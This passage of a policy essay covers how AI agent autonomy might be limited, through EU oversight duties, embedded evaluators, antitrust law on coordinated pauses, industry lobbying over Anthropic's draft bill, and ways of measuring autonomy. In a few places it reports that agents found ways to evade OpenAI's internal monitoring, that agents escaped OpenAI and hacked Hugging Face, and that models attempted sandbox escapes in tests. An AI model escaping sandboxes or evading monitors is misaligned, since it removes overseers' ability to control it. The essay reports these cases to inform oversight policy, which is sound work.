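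Another part of the Act comes closer to limiting autonomy by requiring that a person be able to oversee and stop systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit. The EU scheduled this rule to take effect later than the duties on models, and the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary programming and office work.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, the evaluation group, nearly the same access as its own staff. Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), compares them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto publication. In November OpenAI announced its own arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each assessor has an agreed scope and publishes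 independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Outside assessors have already changed how OpenAI monitors its own agents. For METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), two researchers spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it. They also found that, when they started, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

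Better monitoring of these agents is valuable because they do a growing share of AI research. It doesn't reduce the autonomy of the agents customers use, but assessors with this kind of access could also study how often customers use auto-approve and what goes wrong when they do. The developer would have to agree, because the assessors are there by invitation. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business, whereas METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't order it to change a default.

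### Agreements to slow down and antitrust law

Four developers could negotiate a limit on autonomy among themselves fairly easily, but American antitrust law may forbid it. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, including agreements between rivals to restrict output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement to pause AI development could fall into the stricter category.

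Felstead compares four forms of coordinated pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. In each, developers stop work on a type of model after tests reveal a dangerous ability.

| Form of pause | How it works | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | Developers agree to pause if any of their models fails the tests | Considerable, because a court may see a restriction of output |
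| Shared auditor | Each developer promises the same auditor to pause when any model fails | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests would help the defence |
| Legal requirement | A law obliges developers to pause | None |

An agreement about agents would raise similar problems. If three developers promised one another to require approval before an agent deletes live data, a customer could argue that they had agreed to sell a worse product. If a recognised standards body set the same requirement, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, because American law gives such bodies this protection when they develop standards.

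On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers filed an antitrust lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

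The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement, which Felstead notes is the key element of such a case. He adds that courts have refused to infer one merely because rivals behave alike. Public statements in favour of slowing down are weak evidence, especially as most of the developers' leaders made their support conditional on rules or on what others did. But defending even a weak case costs money, so company lawyers may tell executives to stop talking to rivals about pauses.

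Felstead doubts that ordinary safety cooperation, such as testing each other's models, would break the law. The paper's proposals are mainly meant to remove the fear that it might:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already protects some joint research. The amended law would apply the rule of reason to safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time, open to review and tied to narrow triggers.
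- It could exempt exchanges of information about the risks of frontier models, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and add a safe harbour for AI safety.
- Developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether it currently intends to sue over a proposed plan.

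Only the first would clearly help with a pause. Guidance and review letters also leave private plaintiffs free to sue, as the subscribers did. The old guidelines generally presumed cooperation lawful if the participants together held no more than 20% of the market, but the concentration that makes an agreement among frontier developers practical would have put them over that limit.

Antitrust lawyers have good reason to be wary of broader exemptions, because companies could use a safety agreement to keep prices high or delay a competitor. Most of the experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. A legal duty avoids this problem, because a developer that obeys a law doesn't need an agreement with its rivals. Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" likewise turned to the government. However, developers have a strong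 interest in what such a law says.

### Rules that the gatekeepers help to write

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups organise more easily than large ones. Suppose a weaker rule is worth $1 billion to an industry, and lobbying for it costs $50 million. One of four equal firms would gain $250 million and would pay for the lobbying alone. One of 100 equal firms would gain only $10 million, so none would lobby alone. A regulator therefore has fewer companies to watch in a concentrated industry, but each has more reason to try to influence it.

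This influence can extend to drafting legislation, as Anthropic's bill shows. In June 2026, the company published a framework for regulating frontier AI. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic called for mandatory independent testing and for legal power to block or delay dangerous models. The framework covered biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. By October, Anthropic was circulating a confidential draft bill in Congress, and Politico obtained a copy.

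Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a draft that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

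The draft's list of risks that justify blocking a model no longer includes AI that speeds up AI development, which would put the most autonomous agents to work inside the developers. A model evading its developer's controls is a failure of autonomy, but the threshold of harm is very high. The agents that escaped from OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face in July evaded controls, but presumably did far less than $1 billion of damage. An agent that wrongly deleted records at thousands of small firms, after its users told it to work unattended, would not meet the draft's conditions.

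Critics mainly objected that the bill was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. That depends on whether the order against Fable was lawful. If it was, the government can already act on a much smaller danger than Anthropic's bill would require. If it wasn't, the bill would give the government a narrow power it now lacks. Either way, the government would have struggled to meet the bill's threshold in June, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

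Anthropic promised changes, but its spokesperson defended the proposals as "sensible policies". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework in legislative language, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, such as Amodei's ideas about pacing development, because they were too new. Mowshowitz replies that people who circulate a bill are asking for what is in it, so the draft shows what Anthropic would accept.

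Part of the dispute was about state laws. Anthropic had said in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a federal law should override state laws only "surgically", leaving states free to regulate matters such as child safety. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic conceded the draft's wording on this was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The wording matters for autonomy because a broad version might stop a state from requiring, for example, human approval for agents in its hospitals.

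Anthropic may also have slowed a rival bill. Semafor described a proposal by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune as the only viable one before 2027. In October Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report by Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet, that disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. The report's anonymous sources are weak evidence, and the company may have been asking for something stronger. Cruz described the bill's subject as biological and nuclear threats, so even this bill was not about autonomy in ordinary products. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Mythos's hacking abilities moved Trahan to support a bill with Obernolte. Josh Gottheimer's office likewise responded to the agents that escaped in July by calling for mandatory rules on national security, critical infrastructure and biosecurity.

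AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the November 2026 elections, on different sides. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. Total spending by the election was probably higher than these early commitments.

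The industry's campaign groups had the larger early budget, but Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that they did poorly and that the pro-safety groups did well. Democrats took both houses of Congress by wide margins. AI didn't seem to decide many races, so the groups' records may partly reflect which candidates they backed. Transformer considered strong AI legislation much more likely as a result of the election, but President Trump would still have to sign it.

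This is evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that a few rich firms can buy the rules they want. The firms had opposing aims, the group that had more money early on lost ground, and public criticism made Anthropic revise its bill. But influence over technical details is harder for voters to notice. Few people will read a definition of "human oversight", and the developers know best how its wording would affect their products.

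### What a limit on autonomy would need

A law can't limit autonomy without a way to measure it. Anthropic's June framework would apply to companies above a certain size whose models took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. A model can meet that training threshold whether its user approves every command or none. Measures of a model's conduct are more useful but still incomplete. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Mythos 5.2 tried to escape from a deliberately weakened sandbox in about 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. These rates measure how the models behave in tests, but not how much freedom customers give them.

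A better legal limit would apply to the product in use. A regulator could require approval for certain irreversible actions, or limit how long an agent can access a live system before a person must renew its access. It could also require a bank, for example, to stop 95% of the fake dangerous requests used to test it. With 200 test requests a year, the measured rate would usually be within about three percentage points of the true one, which is accurate enough to identify a bank that stops only 80%.

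Compliance is easiest to check in developers' own products. Anthropic can count the sessions run in each permission mode, and a regulator could require the company to publish the counts and let outside assessors verify them. If another firm writes the harness, the developer sees only the traffic to its model, so the firm that runs the agent would have to keep records of what the agent did and who approved it.

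Rules that cover only American developers would also push some work elsewhere. Suppose their models do 60 of every 100 hours of unattended work, and a new rule would cut that to 30. If customers move 20 of the lost hours to open-weight or foreign models, the total falls only to 90. The EU reduces this shift by applying its rules to any developer that offers a capable enough model in Europe, including foreign companies and those that release open weights. But the EU can't make a developer control a model that people have already downloaded.

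Regulators can close more of the gap by placing duties on the businesses that use agents. A hospital has to obey national law whether its agent runs on Claude or on Kimi. But regulators would then have to oversee many more organizations, because hospitals and banks far outnumber frontier developers. These duties would also do little about people who run open-weight agents on their own computers.
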